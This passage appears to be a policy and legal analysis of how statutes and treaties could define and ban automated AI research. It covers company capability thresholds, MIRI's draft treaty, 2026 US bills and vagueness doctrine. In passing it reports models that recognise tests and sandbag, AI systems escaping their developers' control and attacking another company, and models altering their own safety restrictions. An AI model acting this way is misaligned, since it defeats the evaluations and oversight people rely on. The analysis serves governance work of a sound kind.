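Anthropic gave different answers in two documents the following week. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, it said it didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a filing for its stock offering on November 10, it said the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's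 current and expected progress.

If a statute forbade "a system able to double the rate of AI progress", Anthropic could admit in court that it had met its own threshold and still deny that it possessed a forbidden system. If the statute also covered expected systems, the offense would depend on a forecast. Even without that complication, an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't prove beyond reasonable doubt that the true figure is above 2, nor can it prove that the figure is below 2.

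Whether a system is banned may therefore depend mostly on who has to prove which side of the threshold it is on. In July 2026, after OpenAI models had escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, Fortune (2026) quoted experts who disagreed about whether this met OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber attacks. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a newer model. A law could use the same standard and count a system as over the threshold unless its developer can show that it isn't. This would make enforcement much easier, but it could also ban a harmless model because the available tests were poor.

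### Baselines, self-grading and models that notice the test

Google DeepMind's baseline of "historical rates" will eventually include this year's faster progress unless someone fixes its dates. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2024, but a company founded in 2026 has no 2024 research to compare with. Anthropic's baseline is the period before AI contributed significantly, and people can disagree about when that period ended. METR compared recent progress with the period before October 2025. Anthropic's staff were already using AI then, so METR's baseline may include some of the acceleration METR was trying to detect.

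Anthropic has had trouble wording its own threshold. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. An April revision ruled out that reading. In July Anthropic revised the threshold again to make clear that steady or slowing progress doesn't meet it, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Suppose new ideas have become so hard to find that people alone would make half as much progress as last year, and AI makes up the difference. AI has then doubled the rate of progress people would have managed alone, but the threshold isn't met because progress has only held steady.

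That makes sense for Anthropic's purpose of detecting the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but less so for a ban on automated AI research, since AI systems could be responsible for half of a laboratory's progress without triggering the ban. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company can rewrite its policy twice in five months, but few legislatures could amend a statute that often, and a treaty would be even harder to amend.

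Developers also assess their own systems. The forum post on OpenAI's red line notes that the GPT-5.5 system card names outside evaluators for biology, cyber attacks and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), but none for self-improvement. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes that framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. METR's work at Anthropic is a better example of outside assessment, but Anthropic invited it. METR accepts no payment for its assessments but does accept access and free model use from the companies it studies.

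A statutory ban would make developers' tests of their own models less reliable. A model's score depends on the tools, time and instructions it gets, and testers who don't try hard will find less ability. A developer whose model scores high would have to take some extra precautions under a voluntary framework, but could lose the model under a ban. Google DeepMind argues that nobody will try harder than Google to get research out of its models. That is reasonable for a company that wants to know what its models can do, but a regulator couldn't rely on it for a company that wants to stay under a legal limit.

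The model may also affect the result. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". A model that recognizes a test and underperforms would look legal when it isn't. Records of real work are harder to fake in this way, since a model that underperformed all year wouldn't have accelerated much research. But these records exist only after the research has taken place.

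### Research skill and general skill

The main objection to a capability-based ban is that skill at AI research is hard to separate from general skill at programming and reasoning. An agent that speeds up a kernel has to understand the code, guess what slows it down, change something and measure the result, much as it would to speed up a database. If a legislator sets the threshold low, for example at the work of a junior AI engineer, the law bans most good coding models, whatever their customers use them for.

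Anthropic's early thresholds illustrate the problem. Its 2023 policy tied stricter safeguards to a model's ability to replicate and adapt autonomously. A year later, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, didn't justify those safeguards, and kept it only as a checkpoint for further testing. In 2025 it set a threshold at fully automating entry-level AI research, and in 2026 it set one at replacing the entire research staff or doubling progress.

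A high threshold creates the opposite problem. By the time a model can replace a whole research team, the developer has already built it, and somebody may have stolen it. Google DeepMind warns that unrestricted access to such a model could let anyone with enough computing power quickly reach much stronger capabilities. A ban on *building* the system is also hard to apply, because testers can measure only what already exists. The developer would have to stop at a lower level, leaving a margin for how much the next training run might add. In 2024 Anthropic dropped its own fixed buffer, saying that the science of evaluations couldn't support confident predictions about the right size.

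Research skill and coding skill are partly separate, since models that write most of Anthropic's code still can't replace its researchers. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A ban that tested for research judgment, such as knowing which experiments are worth running, might therefore catch fewer ordinary coding models. But the same judgment is valuable in chemistry and medicine, so the ban could instead catch models useful in those fields.

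The test activities show that a capability clause ignores how a model is used. If a company's model is above the threshold, the clause forbids the data loader repair, the pretraining experiments and the search for a less deceptive model. If the model is below the threshold, the clause permits all of these, including experiments that no person approves. Human approval makes no difference in either case because it isn't a property of the model. The clause never covers the conventional tuning program, which has no general research ability to measure. It also treats a model the same whether the model writes its successor's training data or advertisements.

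### Duties instead of a ban

A capability can trigger required protections instead of a ban. Karnofsky describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer must have certain protections in place once a model has a certain ability, and must delay the model's use or further development if necessary. The three company frameworks mostly work this way. OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying a model at the High level and during development of one at the Critical level. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security against theft of the model, and requires a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before release or high-risk internal use.

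Once its models reach the automated-research threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, check systematically how its models behave, and log all critical AI development work, using AI systems to search the logs for signs of trouble. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap. Anthropic calls those goals public targets, "not hard commitments", so a legislator who copied the threshold would still have to write binding duties.

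The inseparability objection is much less serious if crossing a threshold triggers duties instead of a ban. If a low threshold covers a general coding model by mistake, its developer has to keep records and admit inspectors, but customers can keep using the model. Legislators could also set several thresholds, with light duties at the lowest. Anthropic's policy suggests a similar approach, with less demanding precautions at thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure.

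None of this stops automated AI research, because a developer could keep excellent logs and guard its models well while its agents built the next generation. For a government that wants to halt the research, capability thresholds are more useful for deciding which companies to inspect than for defining the ban. The logs would then provide much of the evidence about instructions, forecasts and results needed to enforce a ban based on purpose or foreseeable effect.

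## Draft treaties and the arms-control texts behind them

A subject-matter definition lists forbidden research topics and applies to anyone who works on them, human or AI. An inspector enforcing it doesn't have to establish why somebody did the research, how well it turned out or what the AI system involved can do. The most detailed examples come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They are the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 reworking of that draft. Both cover research in Article VIII.

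### The five categories

If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* uses the name Restricted Research for five kinds of work:

- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use
- methods for training a model on scattered computers or on ordinary consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
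- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The category on training methods covers most capabilities research. Most of the other categories protect the treaty's hardware controls, since inspectors who count chips can do little about a strong model trained on home computers.

The phrase "efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use" extends the ban to much ordinary engineering. A kernel that makes training cheaper makes development more efficient, and the clause sets no minimum gain. A kernel that only runs finished models is a harder case. Article VIII mentions efficiency in use, but the definitions in the full draft from If Anyone Builds It exclude methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. An engineer could argue that this exclusion covers her kernel, but not if the kernel also runs during training, as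 many do.

Of the test activities, the book draft covers the conventional tuning program, which the purpose, output and capability clauses all left out. Better training settings improve the method, and the draft applies even though no AI took part. It also covers both sets of pretraining experiments, with or without human approval. It covers the search for a less deceptive model if the resulting method also makes models more capable. Article VIII has no exception for good intentions, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, which permits peaceful work on germs. The draft does not cover the test for a dangerous capability. Whether it covers the data loader repair depends on whether fixing a bug counts as improving a method.

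The draft leaves a gap for model-written training data. It counts data generation among the methods but restricts only improvements to methods, so a company that has its model write training data using an existing method does no restricted research, even if no person ever reads the data. The draft's limits on training partly fill this gap. It bans any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, and *An International Agreement* estimates that training gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released openly in 2025, took about five times that many.

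The list covers too much for a legislature that only wants to stop automation. Under it, a doctoral student who invents a better training algorithm with pencil and paper is doing restricted research. But the drafter never has to decide when an AI system carries out work "wholly or mainly", and the rule needs no amendment as agents do more of the research.

### What the revision changed

The November 2025 agreement narrows the list in several places.

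| | Book draft | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement in capability or efficiency | Methods that would "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computing power it takes |
| Decentralized training | All new methods | Methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that aim to evade the training limits |
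| Other approaches to AI | All research | Research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Chip manufacture and design | All improvements | All improvements |
| Exceptions | None in Article VIII; a council may exempt training runs for purposes such as safety evaluation | Research on specific applications that doesn't advance general capabilities |
| Changes to definitions | Majority vote of a fifteen-member council | Subject to veto by the United States or China |

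The added adverbs, "significantly" and "dramatically", probably exempt most kernels and small repairs, but they make the rule harder to apply because neither has a numerical threshold. They are also hard to reconcile with the agreement's commentary, according to which the ban would have to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. If much of the yearly fall in training costs comes from small steps, like the repeated 4 percent gains in the earlier example, a ban on dramatic improvements would still allow much of that decline.

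The narrowing also produces an odd result for hardware. Designing a new AI chip that performs 5 percent better is restricted research, but getting the same gain from an existing chip by writing a better kernel probably isn't.

The agreement permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modeling. But when a method first appears, it is often hard to tell whether it is specific to one application. The transformer, for example, was introduced in a 2017 paper on machine translation. One reader of the agreement suggested banning any system that works well when other researchers copy it into a different field. An inspector could at least test for this, but only after someone has tried the method in another field.

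### Who decides what is banned

Neither draft makes research illegal just by listing it. A Research Controls division sorts Restricted Research into two classes. Countries must monitor Controlled research and let the division review it. They must prohibit Banned research and may not fund, host, teach or publish it. Neither version of Article VIII assigns any topic to either class, so an engineer can't tell from the text whether her kernel work would be a crime or would only need monitoring. The division must answer researchers' questions about the boundaries, but it can also change them.

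Under the book draft, the treaty agency's staff propose new definitions to the council. The council first tries for consensus, but can vote after as little as 24 hours. A quorum is ten of the fifteen members, and a majority of those voting decides, so six votes could be enough. Changing an article's purpose requires the consent of every member state. MIRI's *Summary* describes a more cautious arrangement for the agreement, in which a technical body updates definitions but the United States and China can each veto a change.

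The council in the book draft could keep up with a fast-moving field. But it would also let six governments redefine an offense that courts in every other member country have to punish, perhaps with prison, and many legislatures would refuse to delegate that power. The veto in the agreement removes this problem, but it would let either country block an update that covered a method its own companies had just found.

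*An International Agreement* cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. The Act restricted all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, except what a commission decided was safe to publish. It applied even to facts that a private citizen worked out alone, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret". The comparison supports having an agency draw the line case by case. It also shows how a broad subject-matter rule can get in the way of legitimate work, since Congress had to amend the law in 1954 so that private companies could build a civilian nuclear industry. The courts did not settle whether the doctrine violates free speech. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* over an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

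The drafters acknowledge that their texts are incomplete. The book draft's authors say that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and that many of their numbers are guesses. One of the agreement's authors conceded in an online discussion that they had no good answers on the details of Article VIII. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up by the agreement's first-named author, catalogs 28 ways to check compliance but deliberately leaves open which research to prohibit. *The Closing Window* (2026) also sets that question aside, though it argues that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months.

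### Inspecting researchers who aren't people

Under Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It*, each country has an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighboring fields, explains the limits to them and penalizes violations. The agency also runs a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. A subject-matter rule needs this channel because someone working on a permitted project can accidentally discover a better training method. International inspectors may interview researchers, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in companies that used to do AI research. The later agreement drops the tracking of whereabouts.

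These measures suit a field whose researchers are human. *An International Agreement* puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and a determined agency could interview all of them. Tracking the employment of an AI agent would be of little use, because a company can copy the agent at will. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any such agreement takes effect. *The Closing Window* concludes that restrictions focused on human researchers would then be far less effective.

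Scher sees one advantage in the change, because intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people. An AI reviewer could screen all of a company's code and experiment logs and report only evidence of violations. A subject-matter definition suits this review well, because the reviewer can see a new training algorithm in the code but not its author's motives. The reviewer would still have to distinguish a real advance from a trivial variation, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had tricked it or hidden files from it.

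Small-scale secret research is harder to find. Scher cites an analysis showing that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a widely used AI chip. Both MIRI drafts allow clusters of up to sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities, so a group could plausibly do a good deal of banned research on unmonitored hardware. However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail at larger scale, and testing them at that scale takes more chips and attracts more attention.

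The agreement concentrates on controlling training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. It acknowledges that AI able to automate much of its own development would require controls on use as well, and that these would be more invasive. Agents now write most of the research code at frontier companies, which weakens the original assumption, so a government that adopted the agreement today would probably need controls on use from the start.

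*Treaty-Following AI* suggests another approach, in which states build agents that refuse to violate a designated treaty. It mentions that such a treaty could limit "uncontrollably rapid automated AI research". An agent bound by MIRI's agreement would have to judge whether its next experiment might "dramatically" reduce the cost of training.

### *A Narrow Path* and "found systems"

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, addresses automation directly with the condition "No AIs improving other AIs". Under the plan, AI systems could not play any major role in improving AI, but they could correct typos and write trivial functions.

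A critic objected that the condition would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful, because it depends so heavily on the word "major". The critic would call a function that searches for good training settings trivial, but a regulator could easily disagree. Assistants also speed up work that programmers could do themselves, and the rule sets no threshold for how much saved time counts as a major role. A strict reading would rule out most programming at an AI company, while a loose one would let agents do nearly all the work in small pieces.

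The authors replied that the policy applies only to "found systems", meaning AI systems found through mathematical optimization rather than written by people. Most software would be unaffected, including the conventional tuning program among the test activities. But the critic pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI systems are found in this sense, because training finds their parameters.

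The critic is right about that, but the term is still useful. An inspector can usually tell whether a program runs on trained parameters, so "found systems" separates AI from ordinary software better than the European Commission's 2021 draft did. The term doesn't settle how much help from such a system is too much, which was the original objection. Code written by a language model is also hard to classify, because no person wrote it and no optimization process found it directly.

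In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This red line also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, but the scientists did not define "improve" or specify what the approval should involve.

### "Develop" in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

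MIRI's drafters took some verification language from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and note similar wording in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The negotiators of both treaties left a central term undefined, and governments later disputed what it covered.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. It barred both countries from working to "develop, test, or deploy" such defenses at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. "Develop" could mean anything from making a first sketch to building a working prototype, and the Russian text used a verb closer to "create". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban began when a prototype or experimental model moved from the laboratory to field testing. This line matched what each side could observe, since satellites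 could photograph a test range but not the inside of a laboratory.

In 1983 President Reagan began a large research program on missile defense, including lasers and other weapons in space. In October 1985 his administration announced a new interpretation of the treaty, arguing that the ban on development and testing applied only to the kinds of technology that existed in 1972, namely interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. Under this reading, the United States could develop and test space weapons based on "other physical principles", such as lasers, as long as it didn't deploy them. The administration relied on a statement attached to the treaty, under which the two countries would discuss limits on such systems if anyone created them.

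Smith and several other negotiators rejected this interpretation. Within days the administration said its program would keep to the traditional interpretation for the time being, but insisted that the new one was legally correct. Congress later refused to fund tests that the traditional interpretation ruled out, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993.

The treaty had a joint commission for questions of interpretation, which in 1978 had agreed on what counted as testing a component "in an ABM mode". But the commission could act only when both countries agreed, so it could not overrule either one. The two-country council in MIRI's agreement would have the same weakness.

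The dispute shows the danger of defining banned AI research in terms that seem to refer only to existing technology. The book draft guards against this by stating that its list of methods is incomplete and that new ones may appear. The line between laboratory work and field testing is harder to copy because almost all AI research is laboratory work. The stage most like a field test, a large training run, comes after researchers have found the better method.

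### An explosion of no stated size

The test-ban treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but defines neither term. During the negotiations, the nuclear powers at first wanted to keep the right to conduct small tests, and proposed limits ranging from the force of a few pounds of explosive to more than a hundred tons. In August 1995 France and then the United States endorsed a ban on explosions of any size, and the other nuclear powers followed. The Clinton administration later told the Senate that it had considered a technical definition unnecessary and probably problematic. The United States interprets the treaty as forbidding any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction and permitting those that do not.

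The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty doesn't define "nuclear explosion", which spared its negotiators a long argument about physics, some of it secret. The same disagreement later became a dispute about compliance. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping its testing moratorium to a zero-yield standard, which Russia denied. Very small explosions are hard to detect from abroad, and the treaty's on-site inspections can't begin because too few of the required countries have ratified it.

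The book draft's ban on any gain in efficiency resembles the ban on nuclear tests of any yield. Governments wouldn't have to negotiate a threshold, but a laboratory could make a kernel 1 percent faster without foreign inspectors noticing, and its own government would decide whether that counted as an improvement. Because the agreement uses the word "dramatically", governments could accept the inspectors' measurements and still disagree about whether anyone had broken the rule.

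## Bills and legislative proposals of 2025 and 2026

In September 2026, members of the US Congress announced two bills meant to stop AI systems from building better AI systems. The sponsors of both bills named recursive self-improvement as a target. Two slightly older bills would regulate powerful AI systems without banning any research.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced this bill on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause "advanced" AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has rules in place.

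The definition of superintelligence changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary for the announcement, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The release for the bill's introduction, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity.

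The first wording came close to banning products already on sale. Current models match people at translation, programming and many other tasks, and a prosecutor could reasonably call that a broad range. The second wording is narrower, but a court would still have to decide which humans to compare the system with and how to count domains, such as whether chemistry is one domain or a dozen.

Neither wording mentions AI research. Casar did so in the release, saying the bill would immediately halt other dangerous capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". According to Common Dreams, he said on a press call that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), which is closer to the bill's own terms, reports a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as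 the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify their own functions.

If the bill relies on the phrase "modify its own functions", it could miss much of the research Casar wants to halt. Agents that run pretraining experiments without approval are developing new AI, but they do it by training a separate model and may not change themselves at all. The phrase also covers, in a fairly ordinary sense, an office assistant that writes itself a new tool for reading spreadsheets, which is not AI research. A court would follow the words of the statute and give little weight to Casar's press statement if it conflicted with them.

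His phrase "instead of humans" at least refers to human involvement. But it describes a capacity, and a system that can work without people has that capacity even when people approve every step.

The pause is much broader, and the other provisions may hardly matter while it lasts. Casar said it would not stop all AI systems. After the pause, according to Roll Call, companies would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public deployment. If a company submitted a plan in which agents would choose the experiments, an official could object without needing a statutory definition of automated AI research. But companies would probably dispute what "development" means, as governments did under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A company could describe months of small experiments as research that precedes the development of any particular model.

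Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their summary applies the penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that they apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who violate the law recklessly. An attempt normally requires intent to commit the crime, while recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. A research director who doesn't want a self-improving system, but suspects that her agents are producing one, might be reckless without attempting to violate the bans.

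Companies could lose intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. They would also face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter.

### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, summarized his bill for CNBC in late September, before he had introduced it. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a ban on models that recursively self-improve and on models that "on their own" alter their core objectives or the controls for containing them and shutting them down. The ban would stay in force until the government has safeguards in place and a new agency gives its approval.

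Khanna's ban depends on what a model does, so a coding model that could do AI research but never does any would remain legal. The summary also includes a test for human involvement, "on their own", but it seems to apply only to changes in objectives and controls. The summary leaves open whether a model "recursively self-improves" when engineers supervise the process, which is where Anthropic's and OpenAI's uses of the term differ.

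The criminal penalties are more definite and would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and to anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorized system. Stan mentions no prison term for automated AI research itself. This division seems sensible because it's far easier to prove that somebody switched off a log than that a model improved itself, and an investigator needs the logs to prove almost anything else. Independent auditors inside each frontier company would report directly to the agency, which would also license training and deployment.

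Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who ran for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a similar plan in October. Common Dreams reports that it combines a ban on recursive self-improvement with an agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a pause or shutdown. Because the plan was a campaign platform, it could leave "recursive self-improvement" undefined, which a criminal statute can't safely do.

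### Bills that use numbers

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems for dangerous behavior. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the fine for noncompliance at at least $1 million a day. The bill defines advanced systems by a threshold of 10^26 operations used in training. According to Congress Docket, the testing program would also help Congress assess the risks of superintelligence and of losing human oversight. The program would run for seven years unless Congress renewed it. BillTrack50 lists referral to a Senate committee as the bill's last action.

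The Hawley-Blumenthal definition of superintelligence also covers systems that modify or enhance their own functions, but only if this could plausibly let them escape human control. That condition would exclude an assistant with a spreadsheet tool, and might also exclude agents that improve a model under close supervision. Excluding those agents is fine in a bill about control, but less so in one about the pace of research.

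The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system in an emergency. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, and the company must offer it to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Emergencies include an AI system altering its safety restrictions without authorization, getting unauthorized access to its own parameters, or causing at least ten deaths through unintended conduct.

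These figures appeal to drafters because a company can check them against its accounts. But they fit automated AI research badly, because a model kept for a company's own research has no outside customers and earns no revenue. The law, as Anadolu describes it, might not cover the most capable research agent in the country until its owner started selling it.

The table compares these definitions with the one in the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. A dash means that the published descriptions used here don't cover that point.

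| Proposal | Form of definition | Human-involvement test | Exceptions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capability: superintelligence, or "precursor characteristics" such as modifying its own functions | "Instead of humans", in Casar's description only | AI that isn't "advanced" escapes the pause | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Human Control Over AI Act (summary) | What the model does: self-improvement, or changes to its own objectives and controls | "On their own", for objectives and controls | Activities the agency approves | New federal agency |
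| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Training computation; capability for superintelligence | Escape from human control, within the definition of superintelligence | Systems below the computation threshold | Energy Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Cost and revenue, plus a list of emergencies | Changes made without authorization | Personal, academic and non-commercial use | Secretary of Homeland Security |
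| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Capability to neutralize or circumvent the authorities, plus the inputs for building such a system | None | — | — |

"Precursor" means different things in the British and American bills. The British precursors are inputs such as chips or data, which an official could in principle restrict before any dangerous model existed. The American precursors are characteristics of a finished system, so they can be found only after someone has built it.

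None of the exceptions in the table is for safety research. Under Khanna's plan, a company that wanted to use agents to search for a less deceptive model could ask the agency for approval, if the search counted as self-improvement.

Heads of state also issued a joint statement in September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, responded in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026). He writes that the leaders recognized that companies can't manage the risks of AI alone, and called for an international governance institution. Brakel himself adds the demand to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, citing the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. He wants the limit to last until researchers have made the process safe, but doesn't define recursive self-improvement.

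### Sponsors and critics

The sponsors mainly cite recent incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, and the way governments treat other industries. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar calls frontier AI "less regulated than the average food truck". The announcement also lists past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work that outpaced their safeguards, and accuses all three of failing to act on them.

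Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself. Scholz thinks the most likely result of the current path is an existential catastrophe.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned that China will overtake the United States if the United States regulates AI, and President Trump told the UN that his government would "only encourage superintelligence".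 The Los Angeles Times says the bill has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

Most of these objections are about whether the United States should restrain itself at all, or do so alone, so better drafting wouldn't answer them. To address the concern about acting alone, both new bills direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Khanna says he based his bill on talks with safety groups, including METR and MIRI, and not on what AI executives requested. Unlike Khanna's summary, MIRI's treaty drafts list the research they would restrict.

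### When a criminal law is too vague

If Congress passed one of these bills, the first person charged would probably argue that it was too vague to enforce. The Supreme Court has long held that a criminal law violates the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids, or if it's so loose that police and prosecutors can enforce it however they like.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is probably the most useful case for a drafter. A federal law gave longer sentences to people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime and estimate its risk, rather than look at what the defendant had actually done. After several attempts to make this work, the Court struck the provision down, but it said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply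 a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct.

A ban on what an AI system *could* do has some of the same weakness, because what the system could do depends on the tools, time and instructions that a court imagines giving it. The comparison isn't exact, since testers can at least examine the actual system. A foreseeable-effect test looks safer after *Johnson*, because a jury would apply it to a real research program and to forecasts that its managers had read.

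Vagueness challenges also fail more often than the principle might suggest. A defendant whose own conduct is clearly covered usually can't argue that the law is unclear for someone else, so a company whose agents ran thousands of pretraining experiments with no human involvement would be poorly placed to challenge it. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local licensing rule for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can read the law in advance and may be able to ask the regulator what it means, and that courts can accept looser wording when the penalties are civil. That reasoning favors Khanna's approach of licensing the research and reserving prison for people who disable the safeguards.

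### What an intent requirement adds

Prosecutors usually have to prove a defendant's state of mind as well as the act, and this requirement can keep a court from striking down a somewhat vague law. Drug law faces a problem closely parallel to that of new AI methods. Because chemists can alter a banned drug slightly so that it no longer matches the official list, Congress extended the ban in 1986 to substances "substantially similar" to listed ones. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a man convicted of selling such substances as "bath salts" argued that a loose reading of the law's knowledge requirement would make the law too vague. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove either that he knew the law controlled the substance or that he knew the features that made it a controlled analogue. It added that this kind of requirement reduces concerns about vagueness.

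The knowledge requirement protects people who accidentally do something prohibited, but it helps much less when there is no definite fact to know. A drug dealer can know what a compound is made of and what it does to the people who take it. An engineer can know that her agents started a training run at midnight without asking anyone, but it's hard to say what facts she would need in order to know that a model exceeds humans "across most domains".

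Tom's Guide reports that the Sanders-Casar bill uses a recklessness standard, which protects defendants less than a knowledge standard would. At a company that has published warnings about recursive self-improvement, nearly every senior manager is aware of some risk that the next model will contribute to it. The jury would have to decide whether that risk was serious and unjustifiable, which is close to the question Congress has been unable to settle.

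### Leaving the definition to an agency

Congress could also write a general ban and let an agency work out the details. For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law that it administered. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can give weight to an agency's expertise, but they no longer have to accept its reading when the statute is unclear.

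Under the ruling, Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and judges should then check whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. So if a bill bans "recursive self-improvement" without defining it, the new department can publish its own definition, but a court may replace it. If the bill instructs the department to define the phrase by regulation, within stated limits, the definition is much more likely to survive in court.

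Congress must set the limits on an agency's power by giving it an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has usually applied this requirement leniently, even where people can go to prison. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it upheld the Attorney General's power to ban new drugs temporarily, partly because the law required him to consider factors such as the extent of abuse and the risk to public health. An AI agency with a similar power could add a research method to a banned list within weeks.

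An agency can't extend a precise definition to cover a workaround. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". After a massacre in Las Vegas in 2017, the government decided that the definition covered rifles with bump stocks, attachments that use the recoil to make a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), because the trigger still moved once for every shot.

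### The rules applied to one clause

A drafter could turn Casar's description into a prohibition and add the reported mental state. The result is an illustration and doesn't come from the bill.

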